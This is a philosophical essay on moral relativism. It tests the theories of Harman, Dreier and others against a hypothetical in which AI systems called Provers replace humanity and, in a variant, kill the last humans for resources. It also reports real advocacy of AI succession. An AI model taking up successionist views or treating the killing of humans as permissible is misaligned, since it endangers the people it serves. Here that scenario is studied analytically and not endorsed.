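# Moral relativism and the judgment of human replacement by AI

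## What does it mean for a verdict on human replacement to be relative?

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral standard, and that no standard is absolutely correct. A moral standard ranks acts and outcomes, settling what counts as right, wrong, good or bad for each possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes a wider family of such views, on which things have certain properties, such as being beautiful, justified or morally good, only relative to a framework. Moral relativists have mostly had human societies in mind. Successors (AI systems, uploaded minds or altered descendants that take humanity's place) are a harder case because they could value things that no human society values, and there might be no humans left to hold a human standard.

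### The Provers

In a hypothetical case, humanity has died out by 2300, leaving a population of AI systems called the Provers. They value only proving theorems, have no friendships, and feel neither pleasure nor pain. In 2026 a human, Ada, foresees all this and says, "Humanity's replacement by the Provers is bad" (Claim R). A Prover in 2300 considers the same replacement and denies R. Ada and the Prover agree about the facts, including what the Provers are like and how humans lived. In the basic case, the last humans die without violence. In a variant, the Provers kill them for their resources, so there is an act to judge as well as an outcome.

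"Bad" in R means worse than a future in which humanity carries on and nobody builds the Provers. Three standards give three different answers. Under the standard of human survival, a world is better the longer human beings live in it. Under the standard of welfare, a world is better when the lives in it are better for those who live them, with pleasure and friendship making a life better and pain making it worse. Under the standard of knowledge, a world is better the more theorems anyone proves in it.

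| Standard | Claim R | "The Provers act wrongly in killing the last humans" (variant) |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | True | True |
| Welfare | True if the human lives that never happen would have been good on balance; otherwise false | True if the lives cut short or prevented would have been good on balance; otherwise false |
| Knowledge | False | False, if the resources yield more theorems than the humans would have proved |

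The verdict in the welfare row depends on a fact about the human future that nobody knows, so two people who share the welfare standard can disagree about R without disagreeing about values. The verdict in the knowledge row depends on how narrowly one defines "knowledge". Someone who counted botany and history as well as mathematics might find R true, since the Provers don't pursue botany or history.

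Suppose Ada judges human replacement by the standard of human survival, and the Prover judges it by the standard of knowledge. Their standards need not follow from their species, since humans already disagree about whether AI should replace them.

### The dispute among humans

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that humanity has a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside, as Shapiro (2026) reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Shapiro, once a believer and now an opponent, takes Faggella's term "potentia" to mean the spark of life. The economist Robin Hanson is also friendly to AI, but for a different reason. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and that future AIs are our descendants. He means this literally,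 because in the general theory of Darwinian selection a descendant is a later thing that an earlier thing causes and that shares its tendencies, with or without DNA. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those that inherit most from us and do least harm to our other descendants, and he expects advanced AIs to do well on that test. The Provers would do badly, since they keep our mathematics but drop the rest of our culture, and the Provers of the variant would do worse.

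Émile P. Torres, a critic of such ideas, thinks the dispute is wider than the label "AI successionism" suggests. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still hope that posthumans will supplant our biological species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres counts this hope as favouring extinction too. The dispute also involves some very powerful people. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that runs only to start a larger one). Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) recounts that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Sam Altman, the head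 of OpenAI, had used the same image in 2017 for one of two possible futures; the other was a merger of people and machines. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts those remarks with his more recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

### Three theses that go beyond difference of opinion

Ada and the Prover disagree, and so do Faggella and Torres. Someone who thinks that one standard is correct for everybody can accept that these opinions differ and say that one party to each dispute is mistaken. A set of MIT lecture slides, *True for you, maybe* (2005), lists three other rivals to relativism. Sceptics hold that we lack moral knowledge. Emotivists hold that moral claims describe nothing and are closer to "ouch". Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe something but are false, as claims about witchcraft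 are. Any of these views would explain the disagreement over R, so the disagreement alone is poor evidence for relativism.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the philosopher Gilbert Harman separated three theses that do go further. His examples are Hopi Indians and professional criminals; applying the theses to the Provers extends his work.

Normative moral relativism is a thesis about agents. For it to be true, some pair of agents, A and B, and some moral demand, D, must meet four conditions:

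1. D binds A.
2. D does not bind B.
3. B does not stand outside morality altogether: other moral demands do bind B.
4. The difference does not come from a deeper moral demand that binds them both and merely asks different things of them because their situations differ.

Without the fourth condition, the thesis would be trivial. Drivers ought to keep left in England and right in France, but both are subject to the same demand to drive on the side set by law and custom. The same is true in the variant of the running case. Suppose the Provers may take the humans' resources only because they would otherwise perish, and humans in that position may do the same. Then humans and Provers are subject to the same demands in different circumstances. Normative moral relativism applies only if the ban on killing humans for resources binds Ada but not the Provers, and no deeper moral demand on both explains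 the difference.

Moral judgment relativism holds that the meaning of a moral judgment includes an unspoken reference to the speaker, to some other person or group, or to a set of moral demands. Harman compares moral judgments to uses of the word "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. R would be incomplete in the same way until something in the situation supplied a standard.

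Meta-ethical relativism holds that two conflicting judgments about the same case can both be right. Harman requires that the judgments concern the very same case, that neither rest on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, and that the case not be a borderline one in which either answer would do. This is why Ada and the Prover have to agree about the facts. If the Prover denied R because it believed that humans had lived in constant agony, correcting that belief might end the disagreement.

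A person can hold any one of these theses without the others. Harman mentions an existentialist who thinks agents answer only to the principles they themselves accept. The existentialist can still insist that at most one of two conflicting judgments about an agent is right. Similarly, Ada could grant that the Provers break no demand that applies to them when they kill the last humans, and still maintain that R is true for everyone. Whether the Provers do wrong is a separate question from whether the outcome is bad, and relativism about one does not imply relativism about the other.

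Stojanovic, in *(Metaethical) Relativism*, also distinguishes the metaphysical idea that there is no single, universally valid morality from the semantic idea that the truth of a moral claim varies with some parameter. Among philosophers who accept the semantic idea, speaker relativists take the parameter to be the standard of the person who makes the claim, while assessor relativists take it to be the standard of whoever judges the claim.

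Harman was inclined to accept all three of his theses in some form, and each faces an objection. The objection to normative moral relativism is that something must explain why a moral demand applies to one person and not another, and whatever explains it looks like a deeper demand on both. Harman replies that the explanation can be a principle of rationality, which is not a moral demand. He reasons from two premises. The first is that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or would accept it but for ignorance, faulty reasoning or some mental defect. The second is that people with none of these failings can accept different demands "all the way down". Harman admits that he cannot prove the first premise, and he expects some readers to reject the second. The Provers are defined to fit the second premise, which shows only that one can describe such beings. The variant depends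 on the first premise, because without it the Provers' indifference to human life would be no reason to think that the ban on killing does not apply to them.

Moral judgment relativism has a different difficulty, which is that Ada and the Prover may not contradict each other at all if each silently refers to their own standard. The objection to meta-ethical relativism is that it is incoherent. To call a judgment right is to agree with it, so anyone who calls both Ada and the Prover right seems to hold that the replacement is bad and that it is not. Harman responds by giving "right" a special sense when a relativist applies it to people who are not relativists. Their judgment is right in this sense if the corresponding relative judgment is true in relation to the morality they accept. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a handout on Harman's paper, points out the drawback that "correct"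 in this sense no longer implies literally true.

### The comparison with motion

Harman took that special sense from physics. A Newtonian physicist states the mass of an object and assumes that the figure holds in every frame of reference. Einstein's theory makes that assumption false, but Harman says we still count the measurement as right if it is correct relative to a frame that is not accelerating with respect to the physicist.

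Harman later explained the point using motion in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, an undated reply to two critics. He imagines that Jill looks down from Saturn and says he is moving, while he, on Earth, judges that he is not. Each is right relative to a frame of reference, and there is no further fact about whether he is moving absolutely. Relativists think of R in the same way. The replacement is bad relative to human survival but not relative to knowledge, and there is no further fact about whether it is bad absolutely.

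In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, Stephen Stich doubts that one can hold both this view and a moral standard. He starts from the deflationary theory of truth, according to which calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. A person who accepts that killing animals for food is wrong must then accept that the sentence "killing animals for food is wrong" is true. But Harman's relativist says that no moral framework is true, and a framework consists of such sentences. Harman answers that the deflationary rule fails for relative claims. When Jack says "I am sick", Harman does not take the remark to be true if and only if he himself is sick, and he treats Jill's remark about his motion the same way. If Harman is right, Ada can assert R and also allow that the Prover's denial is true relative to the Prover's standard.

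The comparison makes the relativist's claim intelligible but does not prove it. Physicists gave up absolute simultaneity because a well-tested theory did without it, and the relativist has no moral theory with a comparable record. People also use standards differently from frames of reference. A physicist can switch frames in the middle of a calculation without losing anything, whereas Ada can work out what follows from the standard of knowledge but cannot live by it without giving up much of what she cares about.

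In *Moral relativism is moral realism* (2015), Harman gave up his earlier attempt to state relativism as a claim about the logical form of moral judgments. He instead classed relativism as a version of moral realism, because he thought moralities are real in much the way that languages are.

### Why believing a verdict does not make it true

In a 1978 paper, Harman considers the principle that an act is wrong if some person or group thinks it wrong, and dismisses it as not very plausible. He also doubts that it is a form of relativism, since it looks like a single moral principle for everyone. The principle is close to what people often take relativism to mean, which is that whatever anyone believes is true for that person.

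On the relativist's view, a standard and the facts together make a claim true or false, and people can be wrong about both the facts and what their standard implies. Suppose a neighbour of Ada's holds the standard of welfare and denies R because she believes that the Provers will be blissfully happy, when in fact they will feel nothing. If human lives after 2026 would have been good on balance, R is true relative to her own standard and she is mistaken in denying it. The Prover can make the same kind of mistake. If humans, left alone, would have gone on to build something that proved far more theorems than the Provers ever will, then R is true relative to the standard of knowledge, however sincerely the Prover rejects it.

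In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan discusses a version of relativism in which the code of a person's society settles what that person may do. If the code permits an act, the act is permissible for that person, and anyone who says otherwise "is simply mistaken". The answer varies from society to society, but there is still a fact of the matter for each person. On this view, Ada's opinion of the killing would not count for much, and both she and the Provers would have to consult the Provers' code.

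Relativism does rule out one kind of error. Neither Ada nor the Prover can be mistaken about which standard is absolutely correct, because on this view none is. They can still rank standards. Stich summarizes Harman as holding that some frameworks are better than others, though this claim is also relative to a framework. Ada and the Prover can therefore each sincerely call the other's standard a poor one.

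## How does speaker relativism judge a future without humans?

Speaker relativists think that what Ada says when she asserts R depends partly on her own standard. Their model is the indexical, a word such as "I", "now" or "here" whose reference depends on who is speaking, when or where. Many philosophers therefore call the view indexical relativism, and some recent writers call it contextualism.

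### From "I" to "bad"

In *Demonstratives* (1977), David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning that an indexical such as "I" or "yesterday" has, content and character. The content of a sentence is what a speaker says with it on a particular occasion. If Kaplan says "I was insulted yesterday" today and you say the same words tomorrow, the content differs because you are talking about a different person and a different day. A word's character is the rule of English that both of you follow in using it, such as the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Every competent speaker knows this rule, and it is the same for all of them.

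A sentence gets a truth value in two steps. First, its character and the context of use (the speaker, the time and the place) determine a content. Second, that content and a possible state of the world determine "true" or "false". Suppose Ada and a Prover each say "I am human". The first step yields two contents, that Ada is human and that this Prover is human. At the second step, the facts make Ada's claim true and the Prover's false.

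James Dreier treats moral words in the same way. *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) restates the theory that "wrong" has a character but no fixed content, and that its content in a given context depends on the speaker's "moral system", Dreier's term for a moral standard. The rule for "bad" is therefore that it applies to whatever the speaker's standard ranks as bad. Ada and the Prover both know this rule, and they mean the same by "bad" in the sense in which they mean the same by "I".

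### The link with motivation

In *Internalism and speaker relativism*, Dreier (1990) bases his case for speaker relativism on internalism, the thesis that nobody can sincerely accept a moral judgment without having a motivating reason. Internalists take this connection to be conceptual, so a theory of what it is to accept a moral claim ought to explain it. Speaker relativism offers an explanation. If "wrong", when you say it, refers to what you disapprove of, or would disapprove of under ideal conditions for thinking, then people who call an act wrong will tend to oppose it.

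In an example from *Metaethical Contextualism*, by Silk (2017), Alice says that we must donate to Oxfam, but when Oxfam calls just then, she shows no interest in giving. We might doubt that she meant what she said. We might also doubt that Ada meant it if she asserted R but saw no point in taking an easy opportunity to stop anyone from building the Provers.

Silk also shows that the explanation works only if accepting a standard is itself a motivating state, which a theory about the meaning of words does not settle. Rival theories of moral language can also accommodate the link with motivation. Internalism is therefore a reason to consider speaker relativism, but not to prefer it to every rival, and people who reject internalism do not have that reason.

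An older and simpler theory, meant to secure the same link, took "that is wrong" to mean "I disapprove of that". The Japanese paper *規範的談話の意味論* (roughly, "The semantics of normative discourse") presents Dreier's theory as a repair of this one. If R meant that Ada disapproves of the replacement, she could check it by looking inward and would hardly ever be wrong. If she did misread her feelings, she would be making a moral judgment with no motive behind it, which the older theory was supposed to rule out. Under Dreier's theory, a utilitarian who says that someone ought to do something asserts that the utilitarian system requires it. The system motivates the speaker, who can still make mistakes about what it requires.

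### The truth conditions of R

Dreier's theory implies that R, said in a context c, is true in a world w if and only if the standard of the speaker in c ranks humanity being replaced by the Provers below humanity continuing, given the facts of w. The table applies this rule to two speakers who say the same English sentence.

| Step | Ada in 2026 | A Prover in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| The context supplies a standard | Human survival | Knowledge |
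| The standard fixes the content | Human beings live for a shorter time if the Provers replace them than if humanity carries on | Fewer theorems get proofs if the Provers replace humanity than if humanity carries on |
| The facts of the case | Humanity dies out by 2300 and would otherwise have lasted longer | The Provers prove more theorems than humans would have proved |
| R is | True | False |

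The Prover denies R, and its denial is true because R would be false if the Prover asserted it. Ada's assertion is also true. The two claims are therefore compatible, which again raises doubt about whether Ada and the Prover really disagree. Dreier traces this doubt back to G. E. Moore.

The same steps work for "wrong" in the variant. When Ada says that the Provers act wrongly in killing the last humans, she speaks truly if her standard forbids the killing, whether or not the Provers have any reason to care about it. (Harman's inner judgments, which presuppose that the agent has such a reason, demand more.)

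### A claim about the future

Ada is not talking about herself, as Dreier's example of Alastair shows. Alastair is a committed utilitarian, and would still be one if he knew all the facts and had thought everything through. He says that it is sometimes permissible to imprison a person we know to be innocent. He is attributing to the imprisonment the property of being among the options that produce the most happiness. Anyone could describe that property without using moral words or mentioning Alastair. Dreier compares Alastair to a speaker who says that it rained yesterday. The word "yesterday" picks out a date by its relation to the day of speaking, but the speaker reports only that rain fell on that date.

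Ada's claim works the same way. Her standard determines which claim she makes, and the claim is about how long humanity lasts. To check it, a historian in 2300 would need the date of the last human death and a good estimate of how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Ada's diaries would help only in finding out which standard she held.

This partly answers a common complaint. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, finds it weird that the moral quality of an assault should depend on what someone in another time and place thinks, rather than on the two people involved. Under Dreier's theory, Ada's thoughts in 2026 do not change the events of 2300, and the truth of what she said depends on those events. The answer is only partial because a speaker with a different standard can truly say "the replacement is not bad" about the same events, so the events alone do not determine whether the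 word "bad" fits them.

Making the claim so ordinary also has a drawback, because Dreier accepts that on this theory there are no distinctively moral properties or facts. The fact that makes R true when Ada says it is a fact about the length of human history, and the Prover already accepts it. R even looks trivial, since anyone who knows that humanity dies out by 2300 and would otherwise have carried on can deduce the content of Ada's claim. Brogaard (2008), in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, raises a general form of this problem. Under such a theory, "My moral standards are correct" is true in every possible circumstance, which is not how people understand someone who says it.

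Dreier would have to answer that there is more to a moral remark than its content. He locates the moral quality of Alastair's remark in how Alastair speaks and thinks about the imprisonment. Similarly, by using the word "bad", Ada conveys that she counts a shorter human history as a loss. Her listeners may not know this, and it is not part of the content of her remark.

### Why the verdict does not lapse

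By 2300 no human is alive, and perhaps nobody holds the standard of human survival, to which R is relative. Even so, R need not stop being true. Kaplan's distinction between the context in which someone speaks and the circumstances in which we evaluate what they said shows why.

Kaplan considers the sentence "I do not exist". Nobody can say it truly, but what he says with it would be true in any circumstance in which he did not exist, including circumstances with no speakers. The rule that "I" refers to the speaker fixes the reference when Kaplan speaks, so to search an empty world for a speaker would be "to go off on an irrelevant chase". Times work the same way. If Kaplan says "It will soon be the case that all that is now beautiful is faded", we look at a later time to see whether the things that were beautiful when he spoke have faded.

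Ada's standard became part of her claim when she spoke in 2026. To evaluate that claim in the world of the Provers, we ask how long humans lived there, and nobody in that world needs to supply a standard. Suppose the last Prover shuts down in 2400 and leaves nobody who values anything. Ada's claim is still true in that world, because humans still died out earlier than they otherwise would have.

A Prover that utters R in 2300 says something false, but this does not make Ada's claim false. Kaplan uses an example to warn against a similar confusion. He points at Paul and says, "He now lives in Princeton." If Paul and Charles had swapped places in disguise, the same gesture would have picked out Charles, and Kaplan would have made a different claim. But the claim he actually made is still about Paul, even when we ask whether it would be true in that situation. Likewise, a Prover that utters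 R in 2300 makes a different claim from the one Ada made in 2026.

The truth of Ada's verdict does not depend on anyone remembering it, but this may be less than she wants, because the same reasoning applies to the Prover's verdict. The Prover's claim that the replacement is not bad is about the number of theorems, and it can be evaluated in worlds that contain no Provers. The reasoning also does not commit later speakers to Ada's standard. A human who holds a different standard in 2200 uses the words of R to make a different claim.

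### Reporting what Ada said

The comparison with "I" is hardest to defend when one person reports the views of another. Kaplan contrasts "Otto said 'I am a fool'" with "Otto said that I am a fool". In the first report Otto calls himself a fool, and in the second he calls the reporter one. Kaplan claims that, without some device of quotation, no phrase in English can make an indexical refer to something from another context. He calls imaginary phrases that could do this "monsters". In a footnote he mentions a possible exception, the proverb "Never put off until tomorrow what you can do today", but leaves open what to say about it.

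If "wrong" were an indexical like "I", it should behave the same way. Brian Weatherson's blog post *Moral Subjectivism* (2003) argues that it does not. In his example, a Mr Bigot says that homosexuality is wrong, and Weatherson reports, "Mr Bigot said that homosexuality is wrong." The report is obviously accurate. But if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me", it would mean that Mr Bigot said that Weatherson disapproves of homosexuality, which Mr Bigot never said.

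The argument also counts against Dreier's theory. A Prover that keeps an archive of human opinions might record, "Ada said that humanity's replacement was bad." This is surely correct. Yet if "bad" takes its content from the reporter's standard, the Prover has wrongly recorded that Ada predicted a loss of theorems. The same problem would arise if Ada said in 2026, "The Provers will believe that our replacement is not bad." She would be attributing to them the belief that the replacement does not shorten human history, when they know that it does.

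Relativists can reply that moral words should be compared to "the home team" rather than "I", as Matt Weiner suggested in a comment on the post. If someone in Pittsburgh reports that Brian went to Fenway Park in Boston and said that he rooted for the home team, "the home team" means the Boston team. Weatherson answered that such phrases can also refer to different things within a single sentence. In "Everyone went to a local ball park and cheered for the home team", people may have cheered for different teams. Moral words don't seem to allow this. To Weatherson it sounds like a tautology that if everyone votes for the most virtuous candidate, everyone will vote for the same candidate. Weiner had the same reaction but wondered whether a subjectivist would, so this evidence is less secure than the evidence about "I".

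The word "tall" may look more promising. If we overhear John call Michael Jordan tall, we might report that John believes Jordan is tall, even if our own standard for tallness is higher. Brogaard replies that people who know the standards differ add an explanation, for instance that John doesn't believe Jordan is tall for a professional basketball player. They don't add "but he is mistaken", although they do with moral words. In her example, Mary reports that John believes female infibulation is all right, and can naturally add that he is mistaken. The archivist could say the same of Ada. If it were only noting that she used another standard, it would have no reason to call her mistaken.

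### "Believes" and "knows"

A more flexible relativist could let the person whose view is being reported supply the standard. Some words, such as "might", already work this way. "Jack believes that Smith might be happy" concerns what Jack's information leaves open, not the reporter's. On this view, the archivist's record would be correct, because "bad" after "Ada said that" would follow Ada's standard.

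Weatherson designs his argument in *Attitudes and Relativism* to block this move. Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, believed that helping fugitive slaves was wrong. Weatherson accepts that sentence but rejects "Davis knew that helping fugitive slaves was wrong", because helping them was not wrong. If "wrong" means wrong by Davis's standard, the first sentence is true, but the second may be true too, since Davis may have known that helping them violated his standard. If it means wrong by the reporter's standard, the second sentence is false, but the first misdescribes what Davis believed. Weatherson finds that other context-dependent words work the same way after "believed" and "knew". After either verb, "we" is interpreted from the reporter's perspective, "might" from the believer's, and "tasty" from either. He concludes that "wrong" does not depend on context, and he means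 this to count against assessor relativism too.

The running case has the same pattern. Ada can say that the Prover believes the replacement is not bad. She will not say that the Prover knows it, although the Prover is right about the number of theorems. Someone might object that she refuses only because she is prejudiced against relativism. Weatherson considers this objection in the case of Davis. He grants that it is hard to be sure one is free of prejudice, but the sentence about Davis still sounds false to him, even after a paper that mostly defends relativist theories. He also says he would sooner accept that moral words break the usual pattern than that it is not wrong to torture babies. A strong enough philosophical argument that morality must be either relative or an illusion could therefore outweigh the linguistic evidence.

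Silk, who defends a form of contextualism, replies by finding the same split in an ordinary phrase. Amanda and Billy are playing with three children. Will and Wilma, who are white, are laughing, and Nick, who is not white, is bored. Amanda is a racist and ignores Nick when she says, "The children are laughing." Billy can accept that Amanda thinks the children are laughing but refuse to say that she knows it, even though she knows that Will and Wilma are laughing. Saying that she knows it would mean accepting her assumption that Nick doesn't count. Ada's refusal has a similar explanation. Saying that the Prover knows the replacement is not bad would mean accepting the standard of knowledge, which she rejects.

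This is a good answer to the claim that no other context-dependent expression behaves as "wrong" does, but the split arises more often with "wrong" than with "the children". Silk had to invent a racist and an excluded child to produce it with "the children", whereas any moral disagreement produces it with "wrong". He accepts that contextualists must explain this regularity. He proposes that people making moral claims are usually trying to settle which standard to adopt, and that they do so by speaking as if one standard were already in force. He leaves open whether the full account will beat its rivals.

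Another of Silk's examples is harder for Dreier. Suppose you say that your baby brother Gabriel knows he shouldn't put his fingers into an electrical outlet. Your statement seems true, although Gabriel has no beliefs about anybody's moral standards. Dreier can reply that moral beliefs are not about standards, and that Gabriel's belief, like Alastair's, concerns some ordinary feature of the act. But then Ada's belief that the replacement is bad also has an ordinary content, that human history will be shorter. The Prover believes this too, yet it would be false to report that the Prover believes the replacement is bad. An accurate report has to convey how Ada thinks of the shorter human history. Dreier still needs to explain how the words "believes that" could convey this if, as Kaplan holds, they operate only on content.

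## Can successors do wrong if they have no reason to spare us?

Under Dreier's theory, Ada can truly say that the Provers act wrongly in killing the last humans, because her own standard forbids it. Harman's relativism is stricter, since he thinks it is improper to say that an agent ought not to do something unless the agent has a reason not to do it. The Provers, who care only about theorems, seem to have no reason to spare anyone.

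### Inner judgments

Harman first made this argument in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975; Spanish translation, Harman 2015). He imagines that intelligent aliens with no concern for human life or happiness land on Earth. They have no reason to avoid an act just because it would hurt us. We would fight them and consider them terrible enemies, but Harman finds it odd to say that they ought not to attack us. He also imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. The man's next job is to kill a bank manager, and he would laugh if we begged him not to. Harman finds it just as odd to say that he ought not to do it.

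Harman calls the judgments that sound odd in these cases inner judgments. They include judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. A speaker who makes an inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons to act in the way described. The speaker also endorses those reasons and assumes that the audience does too. Calling someone evil, a traitor or an enemy does not imply any of this.

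The word "ought" blurs the distinction because it has several uses. "The Provers ought not to kill the last humans" could mean that we don't expect them to, that killing would not serve their interests, that the killing would be terrible, or that the Provers would do wrong. Only the last is an inner judgment. "Wrong" is ambiguous too. On Harman's view, Ada can call the killing wrong, but she can't say that it was wrong of the Provers to kill.

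Harman supports this fine distinction with an example. "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak to him, though he has no trouble saying that what Hitler did was wrong. He denies that the size of the crime explains this, because Stalin also killed on a vast scale. Someone who believes that Stalin dreaded the killings but thought the alternative would be even worse can say that it was wrong of Stalin to go ahead. That sounds less odd because this Stalin was open to moral considerations, which Harman thinks could not reach Hitler.

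### The agreement behind "ought"

In Harman's analysis, a moral "ought" relates an agent, a type of act, a set of considerations and some motivating attitudes. Saying that an agent ought to do something means, roughly, that the best reasons support doing it, given those considerations and the agent's attitudes. The speaker and the audience normally share these attitudes, but a speaker can also appeal to attitudes she does not share. For example, a spy might tell the friend who has found him out, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't." Ada could likewise say, without making any moral judgment of her own, that the Provers, as lovers of theorems, ought to take the humans' resources.

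Harman hypothesizes that the shared attitudes are intentions to keep an implicit agreement. A group has such an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others also intend to. The members need not have agreed at any particular moment, and they remain parties as long as they have the intention.

His evidence is that most people think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. For example, they think a doctor must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. This difference is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, but less so if it comes from tacit bargaining between people of unequal power. Everyone gains from a ban on harm, but the rich and strong would give more help than they got under an equally strong duty to help, so they accept only a weak one.

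Lomasky (1979), in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, reports an objection from Christopher New. A strong but poor person has little to fear from weak but rich people and could gain a lot by robbing them, so he has no interest in a ban on harm. This weakens Harman's explanation of human morality, but it fits his view of hostile aliens. If the Provers want resources that humans hold, and humans cannot hurt them, bargaining gives the Provers no reason to agree to leave humans alone.

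Harman's discussion of slavery suggests how this might change. He imagines a society with a tradition of hereditary slavery, whose shared moral understanding contains nothing against it. We can call that society unjust, but Harman thinks it inappropriate to say that it was wrong of the owners to own slaves. Two things could push the owners towards a wider agreement. It is arbitrary to treat people differently because of their birth, and slaves, unlike animals, can organize and threaten to revolt. Humans could make such a threat only while the Provers were still vulnerable. The charge of arbitrariness would have some force if the Provers had agreed to protect one another, but Harman doubts that consistency is enough by itself, and points to our weak and wavering concern for animals.

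### The killers, the outcome and the builders

The table applies Harman's distinction to the variant.

| What Ada says | Can she properly say it, on Harman's view? |
|---|---|
| "It is wrong of the Provers to kill the last humans" | No, because the Provers have no reason to refrain |
| "The killing is wrong" or "It is terrible that this will happen" | Yes |
| "The Provers are our enemies" | Yes, and she can call on people to resist them |
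| "It is wrong of these engineers to build the Provers" | Yes, if the engineers are party to the human agreement |

R is about an outcome, so it belongs with the judgments in the second row. The 1975 argument therefore does not show that R is relative. Harman allows that all moral judgments may be relative to an agreement, but he argues for this only for inner judgments.

In a footnote, Harman credits Thomas Nagel with the observation that we would not say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people merely because the deaths were terrible, but we might say it if we thought the authorities should have had an evacuation plan. The article does not discuss people who create dangerous beings, but "The Provers ought not to have killed the last humans" could similarly be a complaint about the people who built the Provers.

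An engineer who accepts the ban on killing and can foresee what the Provers will do has a reason not to build them. Ada and her audience share that reason, so she can say it is wrong of the engineer to continue. She cannot say this of an engineer who does not care whether humans die, since that person is as far outside the agreement as the employee of Murder, Incorporated. Someone who shares Faggella's belief in succession may still accept the ban on killing, and Ada could then argue with that person about what the ban implies. Harman thinks many moral disputes take this form.

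The case against the engineers is weaker if the last humans die without violence. If the engineers harm nobody, Ada has to show that the human agreement also requires people to keep humanity going. On Harman's account, bargaining is less likely to produce a strong duty of that kind than a ban on killing.

### Is the judgment improper or just pointless?

Lomasky agrees that it is odd to lecture the gangster, but disagrees about why. Telling a friend who has run over a pedestrian "You ought never to have done such a thing" may be unfair, but it makes sense. Saying it to the car would make no sense, because a car, unlike the friend or the gangster, cannot respond to reasons. If we tell the gangster that he ought to kill Ortcutt, he will understand and probably agree, so the opposite advice should make sense too. Lomasky concludes that telling him not to kill is usually pointless, because we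 have no hope of changing his mind, but not a logical error.

He also considers what we might say about the gangster to someone else. Suppose a follower of Kant is horrified by murder but also thinks the gangster should keep his promise to kill Ortcutt. Saying "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" could settle the matter for this person, so the remark serves a purpose even though the gangster would sneer at it.

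This is close to Ada's position. The Provers are more like the gangster than the car, because they respond to reasons about theorems. Ada speaks in 2026 to people who can still decide not to build the Provers, so her condemnation of them has a purpose even if no Prover ever listens.

Lomasky's objection only partly succeeds. Harman calls it "a misuse of language" to say that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt, and Lomasky gives good grounds for thinking that it is not. But a sentence can use language correctly and still imply something false, in this case that the gangster has a reason to hold back. Pointlessness also fails to explain the contrast between Hitler and Stalin, since both are dead and criticism can change neither. And the follower of Kant might take "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" to mean that the killing would be a terrible thing, which Harman allows. Harman relies on his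 own sense of what sounds odd, so readers who find nothing odd in saying that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination have little reason to accept his distinction.

### The Martian test

Harman later devised a test that depends less on what sounds odd. In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, Stich had complained that he did not know how to tell whether someone is a relativist. Harman replied with a question from his classes. Martians land on Earth, no weapon of ours can hurt them, and they have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming us. Would it be wrong of them to harm us? He describes three patterns of answer:

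- A student says that it would not be wrong.
- A student says that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason not to do it. Harman points out that they were supposed to have no reason at all. The student withdraws the claim about the reason, and then the claim that it would be wrong.
- A student begins in the same way, but explains that "no reason" seemed to mean no reason of self-interest. This student does not see how the Martians could lack a moral reason.

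Harman thinks the first pattern strongly suggests that the student is a relativist, and the third that the student is not. He is inclined to think that only relativists could produce the second.

The second inference is doubtful. A student who believes that everyone has moral reasons could withdraw the verdict only to respect the terms of the story, while thinking that no such Martians could exist. Harman also leaves out a fourth answer, that the Martians have no reason to spare us but harming us would still be wrong. He reports no numbers, so the classes are weaker evidence of common opinion than experiments on ordinary speakers.

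An argument in Tilley (1995), *Two Kinds of Moral Relativism*, casts doubt on the first inference as well. Tilley supposes that a demand counts as moral only if it requires acts of a certain kind, perhaps acts that promote human well-being, and that such demands bind only people with desires that could lead them to comply. People without those desires are then subject to no moral demands. There could be a single true morality that does not apply to everyone, and a student who believed in it could say that the Martians do no wrong. That student would not be an absolutist in Harman's sense, since Harman's absolutist thinks that one set of demands applies to everybody, but would not think that the Martians have a different morality either.

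Tilley's argument limits the Provers' value as evidence for relativism. Normative moral relativism, as Harman defined it, requires two agents who are each subject to moral demands, but different ones. The Provers may have rules for sharing proofs, but whether those are moral rules depends on what makes a rule moral. If they are not, the Provers are no evidence that there is more than one morality. Ada still could not show that the Provers did wrong, because an agent subject to no moral demands cannot violate one.

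### An "ought" without a motive

Many philosophers would still say that the Provers ought to spare the humans, whatever they want. To do so they must reject some step of the argument from desires, which Tilley (2004), in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, sets out in this way:

1. A person morally ought to do something only if there is a reason for that person to do it.
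2. A fact is a reason for a person to do something only if it can rationally motivate that person to do it.
3. A fact can rationally motivate a person only if the person has a suitable interest or desire.
4. So a person morally ought to do something only if the person has a suitable interest or desire.

A fact can rationally motivate someone if they would act on it when they were fully aware of it, unhindered, free of competing reasons, and reasoning without defects. Suppose the Provers could spare the humans without losing a single theorem. A Prover that knew the humans would otherwise die would still be indifferent. If it can be indifferent without any defect of reasoning, the loss of human lives is no reason for it to spare them.

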